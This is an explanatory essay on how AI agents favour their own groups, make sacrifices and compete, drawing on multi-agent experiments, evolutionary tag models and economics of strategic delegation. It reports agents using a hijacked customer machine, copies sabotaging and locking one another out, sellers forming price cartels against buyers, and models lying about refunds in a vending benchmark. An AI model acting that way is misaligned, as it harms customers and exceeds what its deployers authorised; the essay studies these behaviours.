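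Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. Chen made 2,304 free offers to switch groups, including to richer ones. Agents on eight of the fifteen models accepted none, and agents on six more accepted at most 10%. But when the richest other group invited them, 93% of gpt-4o agents and all gpt-4o-mini agents joined, compared with at most 3% of agents on six of the models with the strongest favouritism. A rival deployer might be able to recruit agents that run on weaker models simply by inviting them.

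The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the history effect in gpt-4.1-mini and most of it in gpt-4o, but the effect appeared with every wording in nine stronger models.

Earlier studies found that models favour their own group but did not explain why. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared how models and people write about "we" and "they". Text from 44 models was statistically as warm towards the writer's own group as text by people. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders but just as warm towards their own group.

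In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) let agents from six model families interact for 500 turns. According to Chen, trust within groups became self-reinforcing when agents could see group labels. Researchers have treated favouritism that persists after the labels are hidden as a sign of lasting bias. When Chen hid the labels and also renamed the candidates, this favouritism vanished in 14 of 15 models, because the agents had been recognising individuals by name.

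Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether AI agents favour their own group over people. They put 64 agents into two groups and had each choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where more for one meant less for the other. Agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of people, but it could return when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with a person. Wang and colleagues explain this as a bias absorbed from human data and held back by a learned norm about how to treat people. The agents gave up nothing of their own in this task, so the bias might shrink if favouring their group required a sacrifice. Even so, an agent might treat a customer worse if it mistakes them for another company's software.

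Group membership also affects whose information agents accept. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer to a question that a model had to answer. Without group labels, 12 open models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. The rate was 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another, though it did not fall significantly when the other group was made up of people. When one outsider gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer even more often, 21.4% of the time. An agent in a mixed team might therefore ignore a correct warning because it comes from another company's model. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

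### Wider and narrower circles

Some models will accept a loss for the sake of a group of hundreds. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated 225 agents who chose where to live among nine districts with room for 50 each. Residents score highest when their district is half full, and they score higher in a slightly crowded district than in a slightly empty one. If one district has 30 residents and another has 20, each resident scores 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second. An agent that moves from the first to the second then scores 0.84. This is a sacrifice by the definition used here, because the agent loses 0.06 while everyone else in both districts gains, raising the total score by 1.32.

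Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently put everyone's total satisfaction first, even when that left them worse off. Three other models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, mostly looked after themselves but became more altruistic when they had a shared message board. But the prompt told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and everyone's, so the experiment measures how much a model gives up for a group specified in its instructions. It doesn't show which group the model would choose by itself.

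Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated competition between agents that differed in whom they cared about. In a society of hunter-gatherers, agents run by GPT-5-mini gathered plants, hunted together, shared or stole health points, and had children. Each simulation started with two agents of each of four types, described in the prompt. Selfish agents cared only for themselves, kin-focused agents for their family, reciprocal agents for those who shared their concern for others, and universal agents for everybody. Children inherited their parents' type. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each type still had living members after 80 steps.

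| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Half as many chances to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted the universal agents' help and spent the surplus on their own children. One kin-focused agent gave its offspring so much health that it could not recover. When food was scarce, the kin-focused type died out in every run, while reciprocal agents shared within a coalition and kept free riders out. Selfish agents sometimes killed one another because they saw each other as competitors. When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived every time, since they helped everyone and didn't need to judge anyone's type. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative partner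 for a selfish one.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best circle of concern depends on how hard it is to judge others, and that universal agents do best when judging is hard. Only the runs with hidden types clearly support this. Fewer chances to talk should also make judging harder, but in that setting reciprocal agents survived in three of four runs and universal agents in two, a difference too small to mean much.

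The simulation still suggests a risk in AI agents counting only their copies, their closest parallel to kin, as their group. Agents that help only their own kind can prosper while others help them without expecting help in return, but they may struggle when they need outsiders' cooperation and outsiders have become selective about whom they help. The comparison is loose because the simulation did not set whole groups against each other, as rival deployers do.

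### Did the July 2026 agents identify as a swarm?

It is hard to tell whom the July 2026 agents counted as their group, because several boundaries fit them at once. Most had different tasks, so they were not a team in the usual sense. They ran on two models, so they were not all copies, but about 95% ran on the same one, and all of them worked for OpenAI. Testing whether their group extended to any AI agent would have required a rival company's agent on the board. Many agents named themselves after their tasks, so a name on the board did not reveal which model was behind it. Perhaps the agents helped anyone who posted there.

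Some agents defined their group more narrowly. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents with the same task formed "exact task teams". PHASEONE10841, which had started the board, handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], an agent with the same task and a far larger budget. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the data it wanted, partly "to avoid swarm". The agents gave less weight to people outside the board, as shown by their use of a hijacked machine that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. But when one agent suggested using the machine to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

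The essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that it matters that some agents called the collective a "swarm" in their reasoning and messages. It cites *The Artificial Self*, a paper by Douglas and colleagues, which found that a model can identify with its weights, its current instance, its persona or its model family, that a conversation can easily change this identity, and that the identity affects what the model does. A swarm identity could then have spread through the board, because an agent addressed as a member would write more like one, and its messages would influence the next reader. Such an agent would defer to tasks from other agents, copy those agents and put the collective first.

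A reader's reply to the essay offers a simpler explanation, that agents helped others because others might then help them. The reader argues that training rewards each agent for reaching its own goal, so helping is a means to that goal. The essay's author answers that both explanations could be partly true.

The idea that agents helped each other as a means to an end fits most of what they did, but not the reports that some arranged to send after their own runs had ended. Those agents might have sent the reports because they identified with the whole swarm, but obedience learned in training would also explain it.

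Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* suggests a third possibility, using the example of Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a power station perfectly while believing that it serves a "Master". The belief is false, but Cutie's good work may depend on it. Similarly, writing "swarm" might steer what an agent does next even though the word does not describe what is driving the agent.

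Chen's results are a reason to be cautious about what agents say about their group. After moving to a new group, agents on some models said they still preferred the old one but gave their points to strangers with the new label. One could instead replace "swarm" with a neutral term in the messages an agent reads and see whether it still takes risks for the others, which would be a better test than counting words.

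### Marks that free riders can copy

An agent has to recognise the members of its group, however the group is defined. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Richard Dawkins later called this the green-beard effect. Free riders can exploit it by carrying the mark without helping.

Suppose a share q of marked agents help anyone with the mark, each losing 1 to give the receiver 3, while the rest are free riders who carry the mark but don't help. When two marked agents meet, a helper gains 3q − 1 on average and a free rider gains 3q. Free riders therefore always do better, and they spread until hardly any helpers are left.

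Now suppose helpers recognise a free rider with probability d and never mistake another helper for one. A free rider then gets only 3q(1 − d), and helpers do better if

d > 1/(1 + 2q).

Helpers need to spot only one free rider in three if nearly all marked agents are helpers, but more than five in six if only a tenth are. Keeping free riders out is therefore much easier than getting rid of them once they are common.

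The best-known tag model, which Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published in 2001, seemed to show that arbitrary marks could sustain cooperation among strangers. Each agent had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helped a randomly chosen partner if the difference between their tags was no larger than its tolerance. More successful agents left more copies, whose tags and tolerances occasionally changed at random. Agents came to help in roughly three quarters of meetings. From time to time, a cluster of agents with similar tags became too tolerant, and less tolerant agents exploited and replaced them.

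Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model had ruled out free riders, because even an agent with zero tolerance had to help a partner with an identical tag. When they let agents refuse to help anyone, cooperation did not evolve. Developers could try to impose the original rule on AI agents by training them always to help holders of a certain mark, but further training that rewards each agent for its own score would work against it.

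In later models, which allow free riders, the mark alone is not enough to sustain helping. In 2006, Ross Hammond and Axelrod placed agents of four colours on a grid, where each inherited its colour separately from its willingness to help its own colour and other colours. About three quarters came to help only their own colour. But children settled next to their parents, so neighbours of the same colour were often relatives, and the mark worked largely because it indicated relatedness. Also in 2006, Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen showed that helpers can survive by changing marks. When free riders take over one beard colour, helpers with a rarer colour gain an advantage, until free riders copy that one too.

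Language models can be exploited in the same way. After a history of favouritism, agents on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested also favoured strangers who carried their group's label. A label in a message is easy to copy. Writing style is no better for identifying the group, because a rival's agents that run on the same model write the same way.

The July agents ran into this problem on their board, where anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to post public keys and sign their messages with the matching private keys, so that others could check that the same agent had written them. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A key showed only that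 two messages came from the same sender, and nothing on the board proved who that sender was.

A deployer can do better by issuing keys to its agents and keeping a list of those keys. A teammate that runs on a different model would then have a valid key, while a rival's copy of the same model would not, so the keys would mark the boundary the deployer wants. This works only if no agent leaks its key. A key also proves only membership, so a free rider inside the company would have one too.

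To identify free riders, agents need a record of what each member has done. When choosing between an established member and a newcomer to the group, most of Chen's models gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. This preference protects a group against strangers who copy its label. It also puts a deployer's own new agents at a disadvantage, unless they can take over the records of the agents they replace.

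## What competing deployers would choose

Deployers can decide what their agents will do for a group, as well as who belongs to it. If teams whose members make sacrifices win more business, rivalry should make such agents common. This argument has three premises:

1. Deployers can choose how much their agents give up for their own team.
2. Teams whose members give up more win more often.
3. Other deployers copy the winners' choice.

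Self-sacrificing agents need not gain anything themselves, because the deployer collects the team's total payoff and picks the model. A deployer that thinks ahead could choose such agents before selection between groups has had time to favor them.

### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose two deployers, each with a team of five agents, compete for a contract worth 100 points. An agent loses 1 point for each unit of effort it makes. A team's chance of winning is its share of the two teams' total effort, and the winning team's agents split the 100 points equally. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) studies contests of this form.

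If one team puts in X units of effort and the other Y, one more unit from the first team raises its chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². A selfish agent values only its own 20 points of the prize, so it adds effort until 20Y/(X + Y)² = 1. A devoted agent values its teammates' points as much as its own, so it adds effort until 100Y/(X + Y)² = 1.

- If both teams are selfish, each puts in 5 units and wins half the time, so its deployer gets 50 − 5 = 45.
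- If both are devoted, each puts in 25 units and still wins half the time, which leaves 50 − 25 = 25.
- If only one is devoted, it puts in 13.9 units against 2.8 and wins five times out of six. Its deployer gets 83.3 − 13.9 = 69.4, and the other gets 16.7 − 2.8 = 13.9.

| A deployer's payoff | Rival's team is selfish | Rival's team is devoted |
|---|---|---|
| Own team is selfish | 45 | 13.9 |
| Own team is devoted | 69.4 | 25 |

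Each deployer does better with devoted agents whatever its rival does, so both choose devotion, and each ends up with 25 instead of 45. The agents' sacrifices are real, because a devoted agent gives up 1 point for its last unit of effort and gets back only 0.2, while its four teammates share the other 0.8.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish two ways in which people can do badly when agents act for them. An agent may not do what its principal wants (a control problem), or the agents may work badly together (a cooperation problem). Devoted teams solve the control problem completely, because each does exactly what its deployer would do in its place, but the deployers still lose 40 points between them because of the cooperation problem.

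Those 40 points are lost to extra effort, 50 units instead of 10, for a prize that stays at 100. The effort is wasted if it goes into advertising that cancels out, but customers gain if it goes into better products. If each unit is worth more than 1 point to people outside the contest, they gain more than the deployers lose, and society is better off with devoted teams. The developer may also benefit if effort consists mostly of computing that deployers buy from it, because two devoted teams use five times as much as two selfish ones.

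### What owners tell their managers

Economists in the 1980s studied a similar choice, asking what goals competing owners should give their managers. John Vickers began this work on "strategic delegation" in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) gave it a widely used form. In their model, two owners who care only about profit each choose how much of their manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce.

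Suppose two firms sell at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, sells them at 60 and earns 400. If one owner also rewards sales, that firm's manager sells more aggressively, and the other manager, knowing this, cuts production to keep the price from falling too far. With the best contract for its owner, the first firm earns 450 and the second 225. When both owners reward sales, each bases 70% of the incentive on profit and 30% on sales, the price falls to 52, and each firm earns 288.

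Together the owners lose 224, but customers gain 352 from lower prices and higher output. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017), in *The Bargaining-sales-delegation Game*, describe the usual result as a prisoner's dilemma for owners. They find that the dilemma disappears when owners must bargain with managers over the contract, because neither owner then rewards sales.

Rivalry can also favour restraint. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, since the rival will then raise its own. Profits go up and customers pay more. Deployers whose agents set prices might therefore prefer gentle agents to devoted ones. As the number of firms grows, one manager's incentives have less effect on what the others do, and with very many rivals, owners reward profit alone.

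The number of rivals seems to affect sales bonuses and altruism towards teammates differently. According to Cheikbossian's *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods* (2021), evolution is more likely to produce such altruism when more groups compete, or when members' efforts complement each other, as they would if one agent's code were useless without another's tests. The difference arises because altruism reduces free riding inside the team, whereas a sales bonus works by changing what a rival does.

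### Does the rival have to notice?

A contract can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) summarises a 1991 result by Michael Katz that, if outsiders cannot see the contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. A similar rule holds for the evolution of preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains that only efficient outcomes survive when players can see each other's preferences, but self-interest is hard to displace when they cannot.

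Even so, devotion can be a hidden advantage in the contest. The table compares a selfish rival team that does not notice its opponent has changed, and so keeps putting in 5 units, with one that notices and adjusts. The last row adds fanatical agents, which act as if the prize were worth 500 to their team.

| The deployer's agents | Payoff if the rival team notices | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
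| Selfish | 45 | 45 |
| Devoted | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| Fanatical | 77.7 | 45 |

Devotion benefits a deployer even in secret because it stops the agents from free riding on each other. If the rival team can see the devotion, the deployer gains another 9 points because the rival reduces its effort. Fanaticism goes beyond the deployer's own interest, so it helps only if the rival sees it and is discouraged. In secret, it makes agents put in 45 points of effort when 17 would be enough. Katz's result is consistent with this. A deployer that did all the work itself would put in as much effort as a devoted team, so devotion leads to the same outcome as having no delegates.

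Rivals could learn about agents' dispositions in several ways. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to work out each other's incentives through repeated dealings. Koçkesen and Ok show that the mere act of hiring a delegate can reveal something about the delegate's orders. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the second player decides for itself, it will accept $1. If it pays to hire a delegate, the proposer may infer that the delegate has orders to refuse $1, since otherwise hiring one would be pointless. A company that visibly pays for a special team of agents could send a similar signal.

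Technical standards do not yet go this far. The Agent2Agent protocol requires an agent to publish an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider and capabilities, but Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

Visibility can also help rivals escape the dilemma. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, delegates can bring about any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another. In the contest, each deployer could announce that its team will stay selfish as long as the other team does and otherwise become devoted. A deployer that broke the truce would then earn 25 instead of 69.4, so both would keep to it and earn 45 each. If customers benefit from the teams' effort, however, the truce is a cartel that harms them.

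A one-sided promise of restraint is harder to sustain. Ao and Wu imagine users who play a one-off prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some users are selfish, while others want to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. Each can choose an unconstrained agent or a "moral" one that cannot defect. Because the other side sees this choice, users can reassure well-meaning partners by choosing a moral agent, so people who would otherwise have distrusted each other can cooperate.

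Selfish users also see the promise and exploit it. They earn more and become more common, until too few well-meaning partners remain for a moral agent to be worth having, and demand falls to zero. If users may refuse to deal with the owners of unconstrained agents, there is also an equilibrium in which both kinds of user choose moral agents. The model concerns restraint towards the other side, so it offers little evidence about sacrifice within a team. But it shows how a disposition that gives its first buyers an advantage can eventually eliminate demand for itself.

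### How deployers buy agents

In the contest, a deployer picks one disposition for a whole team and judges the team by its earnings. Suppose it instead buys its five agents from several suppliers, and only one of them is devoted. Against a selfish team, the devoted agent puts in all 13.9 units if it has the capacity, because its teammates would earn only 0.2 points for each unit they added. The team still earns 69.4 points, but the devoted agent ends up with only 2.8 (16.7 − 13.9), while each teammate gets 16.7. If the deployer replaced its lowest scorer, it would drop the agent responsible for its success, and the deployer's payoff would fall to 45.

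Konrad and Morath find that little sacrifice survives if selection always works on individuals. They look for the effort from which no single player can depart and do better than the average of the others. Here that is 1.1 units per agent, or 5.6 per team, compared with 5 for selfish teams and 25 for devoted ones. An agent would make this effort if it valued a teammate's gain at one thirty-sixth of its own, or if it cared nothing for its teammates but valued each rival's loss at one forty-fifth of its own gain. This holds even if the players cannot see each other's preferences, so it is an exception to the rule that hidden preferences favour pure self-interest.

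Many buyers compare models on benchmarks in which an agent works alone. These benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of devotion, because the agent has no teammates to make sacrifices for. A devoted model could score lower if the training that produced its devotion made it slightly worse at everything else. In the contest, devotion would be worth having even if it made every unit of effort a third less effective, but a deployer that relied on the benchmark would see only the loss. Willis and colleagues likewise warn developers that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still destabilise cooperation when many agents use it.

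Rivals that rent the same devoted model each win half their contests, as they did when both were selfish. Their effort has risen from 5 to 25 but they win no more often, so devotion looks like a waste of money, although a deployer that gave it up alone would see its payoff fall from 25 to 13.9. Deployers also can't use victories to decide which model to copy, because under the Price equation, selection between groups requires groups that differ.

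Teams may also win for reasons unrelated to effort. Suppose customers can hardly tell one team's work from another's, so doubling a team's effort raises its odds of winning by only 15%. A deployer facing a selfish team then gains about 4 points, instead of 24, by switching from selfish to devoted agents. The second premise fails altogether when the sacrifice produces nothing, as in July 2026.

Deployers may not be able to tell how much their agents are sacrificing, either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an orchestrator may lack information about a subagent before giving it a job (hidden information) and may not see what the subagent does afterwards (hidden action). Monitoring helps, but the orchestrator's context is too limited for it to read everything its subagents read and write. A subagent that holds back effort can therefore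 look much like one that had a difficult task.

Deployers could also test agents before buying them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties to measure, including altruism (how readily an agent helps others when doing so leaves it worse off), impartiality between partners and how easily others can exploit it. The foundation considers simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma weak evidence, because small changes in wording alter what agents do, models have probably encountered these games in training, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent might also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, and stop as it becomes more capable. The foundation suggests measuring one property at a time across many tasks.

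The choice between an individual and a team standard may matter more than any of these tests.

| What the deployer does | Effect on sacrifice for the team |
|---|---|
| Buys whole teams and renews those that earn most | Rewards it, if customers notice the difference |
| Ranks agents within a team and replaces the lowest scorers | Erodes it |
| Compares models on tasks they do alone | Ignores it, or erodes it if it costs some ability |
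| Rents the same model as its rivals | Gives no advantage, though dropping it alone would hurt |
| Agrees with its rivals to limit effort | Erodes it, perhaps at customers' expense |

Some people may not want to let an agent choose for them at all. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated to autonomous agents. Delegation worked as a commitment because participants could not change course during the game. But gains in one experiment were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

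### Two experiments in which success spreads attitudes

In two simulations, attitudes towards others spread according to what individual players earn, as they would if deployers compared agents one at a time. Neither simulation includes teams that compete for a prize.

The first is the simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which users imitate peers with higher payoffs. It used GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies and turned them into code. In the public goods game, the group's contributions doubled before everyone shared them. In the collective-risk game, everyone gained if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players drew on a shared stock that could run out.

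In each generation, users played four games of 20 rounds each in random groups, and saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones. A user then copied a random peer half the time if the two had earned the same, and up to 73% of the time if the peer had earned far more. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. The table shows the share of users with a collective attitude at the end, and total payoffs on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

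| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfishness won in the large groups in every game, but in groups of four the collective attitude survived in two of the three games. Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason, since small random groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players, which then earn a lot.

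Grouping alone probably cannot explain the cooperation in this public goods game. For contributors to spread that way, differences between groups would have to make up more than half of the variance, and in random groups of four they make up about a quarter. The strategies could also react to the previous round, so players could stop contributing when too few others did. This works better in a group of four than in a larger group because one player's choice is easier to notice.

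When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the shared-stock game. It rose slightly, to 24%, in the collective-risk game. Total payoffs in the shared-stock game still rose, to 94%, because 87% of users now ran Gemini with selfish instructions, and its selfish strategies used the stock sparingly in small groups. The attitude a user selects is therefore only a rough guide to what the agent will do, but users had no better one, because an agent's strategy is usually opaque to the person deploying it.

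Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) got a more hopeful result with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies played one another in pairs for 1,000 rounds, and in some conditions 10% of moves flipped at random. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which successful agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces an agent chosen at random, until all 12 share one attitude. If attitudes made no difference to success, each would take over at a rate equal to its share of the starting population. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt style and starting conditions.

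| Starting population | Aggression's share at the start | Aggression takes over, no random flips | Aggression takes over, with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% of runs | 14–40% of runs |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% of runs | 52–77% of runs |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. From a balanced start without flips, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. When aggressive agents began with a two-thirds majority and moves did not flip, they took over in fewer than two-thirds of runs in every combination. With both an aggressive majority and random flips, aggression won most runs, but it won more than two-thirds of them in only three combinations. (The paper's text lists two, but its table shows a third, at 70%.) Flips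 hurt cooperation because strategies that answer defection with defection also punish accidental defections.

The models differed a lot. With flips and an aggressive majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up aggressive in as many as 77% of runs, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini under one prompt style did so in 52%. Google's two models also differed considerably from each other, so the supplier is not a reliable guide to a model's behaviour. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so coding skill may explain some of the gap. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy usually brought the earnings of aggressive strategies closer to those of cooperative ones, so deployers that refine their agents' strategies could make aggression more viable.

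Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference from Willis and colleagues' results. The games themselves may also explain it. In a long match between two players, a cooperative strategy can punish a partner that exploits it. In an anonymous group of 64, it can only stop contributing, which hurts 63 others, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. Deployers that choose agents by individual earnings may therefore end up with cooperative agents for long dealings with a single partner and selfish ones for services shared by many.

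## What AI agents do when their aims or owners conflict

In the simulations by Willis and colleagues and by Zúñiga Bolívar, language models wrote strategies in advance and programs played them. Agents that decide as events unfold can come into conflict even when nobody intended it, and can make deals with rivals without their deployers asking them to.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

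In its August 2026 study of groups of agents, Anthropic started three agents on the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Since all three were changing the same server, at most one could succeed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of four hours for each model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

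- **Truce:** all three agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents give up.
- **No settlement:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another's work. The models differed in how the conflict ended. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

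Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. Agents then apologised, undid their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos agent locked the others out before letting them back in and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily get along better with others and may resort to force sooner.

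### What this does to the argument from copies

According to the argument from copies, agents with the same weights behave alike, so none of them takes advantage of the others. These copies did behave alike, and they fought because each put its own assignment first. A habit of finishing the assigned job helps agents that share a job but causes conflict between agents whose jobs are incompatible.

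The argument is about what selection would favour over many rounds if whole groups competed, not whether copies of today's models will help one another, so these fights do not refute it. They do show that a deployer can't rely on shared weights to stop its own agents from fighting. The agents may also not have known they were facing copies. One Mythos Preview agent worried that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues".

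Copies can also do badly when their instructions are the same. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents, which could talk to each other, all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, lowering everyone's rewards. Two players that are certain to make the same choice do better to cooperate, because in the version used earlier each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

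In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on their prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

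### When the losers of a tournament concede

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the conflict with a tournament that the fastest version of the software would win. The agent working in the language Rust expected to do well on speed. It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral, while warning itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, conceded, and gave up their assignments.

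A losing agent's decision to concede is the nearest thing to sacrifice in the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued fighting gives each of three agents a 20% chance of getting its version accepted, so the expected number of successes is 0.6. A fair tournament gives each a one-in-three chance and a total of 1, so agreeing to it is in everyone's interest. An agent that loses could still go back to fighting. If it concedes instead, it gives up its 20% chance and raises the expected total by 0.4, which meets the definition of sacrifice. Conceding is not a sacrifice if the agent expects the winner to lock it out anyway, because it then gives up nothing.

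Whether agents should give in like this depends on who owns them. If all three work for one company, that company gets working software in one language, although the agents should perhaps have asked which language it wanted. If each works for a different company, the two that gave in have sacrificed their owners' interests without permission. A deployer may want its agents to give in easily to colleagues but not to competitors.

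### Cooperation inside a group, collusion between rivals

Agents readily reach agreements with competitors. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers with a private channel quickly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one seller argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. Every model tested in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also used a message channel to form a cartel, although no prompt suggested it. The agents enforced price floors and took turns making the profitable trades.

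An agent that lets another agent take a profitable trade looks much like one that makes a sacrifice for its group, but the two cases differ in who belongs to the group and where the gain comes from.

| | Cooperation inside a group | Collusion between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents work together | One deployer's | Competing deployers' |
| Where the gain comes from | More or better work | Higher prices |
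| Who pays for it | The agents that contribute | Buyers |
| What a cheat gains | The others' work for free | The others' customers |

An example from a simulated vending-machine business shows why collusion rarely requires sacrifice. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

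Suppose three sellers serve customers who buy 300 bottles a day, always at the lowest price. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, while the others make nothing. On a single day, a seller that keeps to the $2.15 floor gives up $127 and leaves the other two with $130 between them. That is technically a sacrifice, but it raises the sellers' total profit by only $3.

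If the sellers meet day after day, and cheating leads to a price war that leaves nobody any profit, keeping to the floor pays as long as

65/(1 − δ) ≥ 192,

where δ is the chance of another day. The threshold is about two in three. With eight sellers sharing the same customers, it is about seven in eight. In a business that runs for a year, a purely selfish seller should therefore keep the agreement if it expects the others to do so and to retaliate against cheating. This is reciprocity, and the agent gives up nothing in the long run.

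The sellers' gain also comes from the buyers, who pay 65 cents more per bottle than it cost the sellers, whereas a contribution in the five-agent game adds 2 points to the group's total without taking them from anyone. Price agreements are therefore good evidence that agents of different owners can work together against the people they serve, though weak evidence that agents will sacrifice themselves for a group.

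### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench, a test made by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. It has to find suppliers by email, negotiate, stock the machine and set prices. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and are scored individually, with no teammates. They can write to each other, trade and send each other money.

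According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to its dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better but did worse in business because it fell for scams more often and got worse deals from other agents.

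The table gives the average final balance in the version where each model runs its business alone. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

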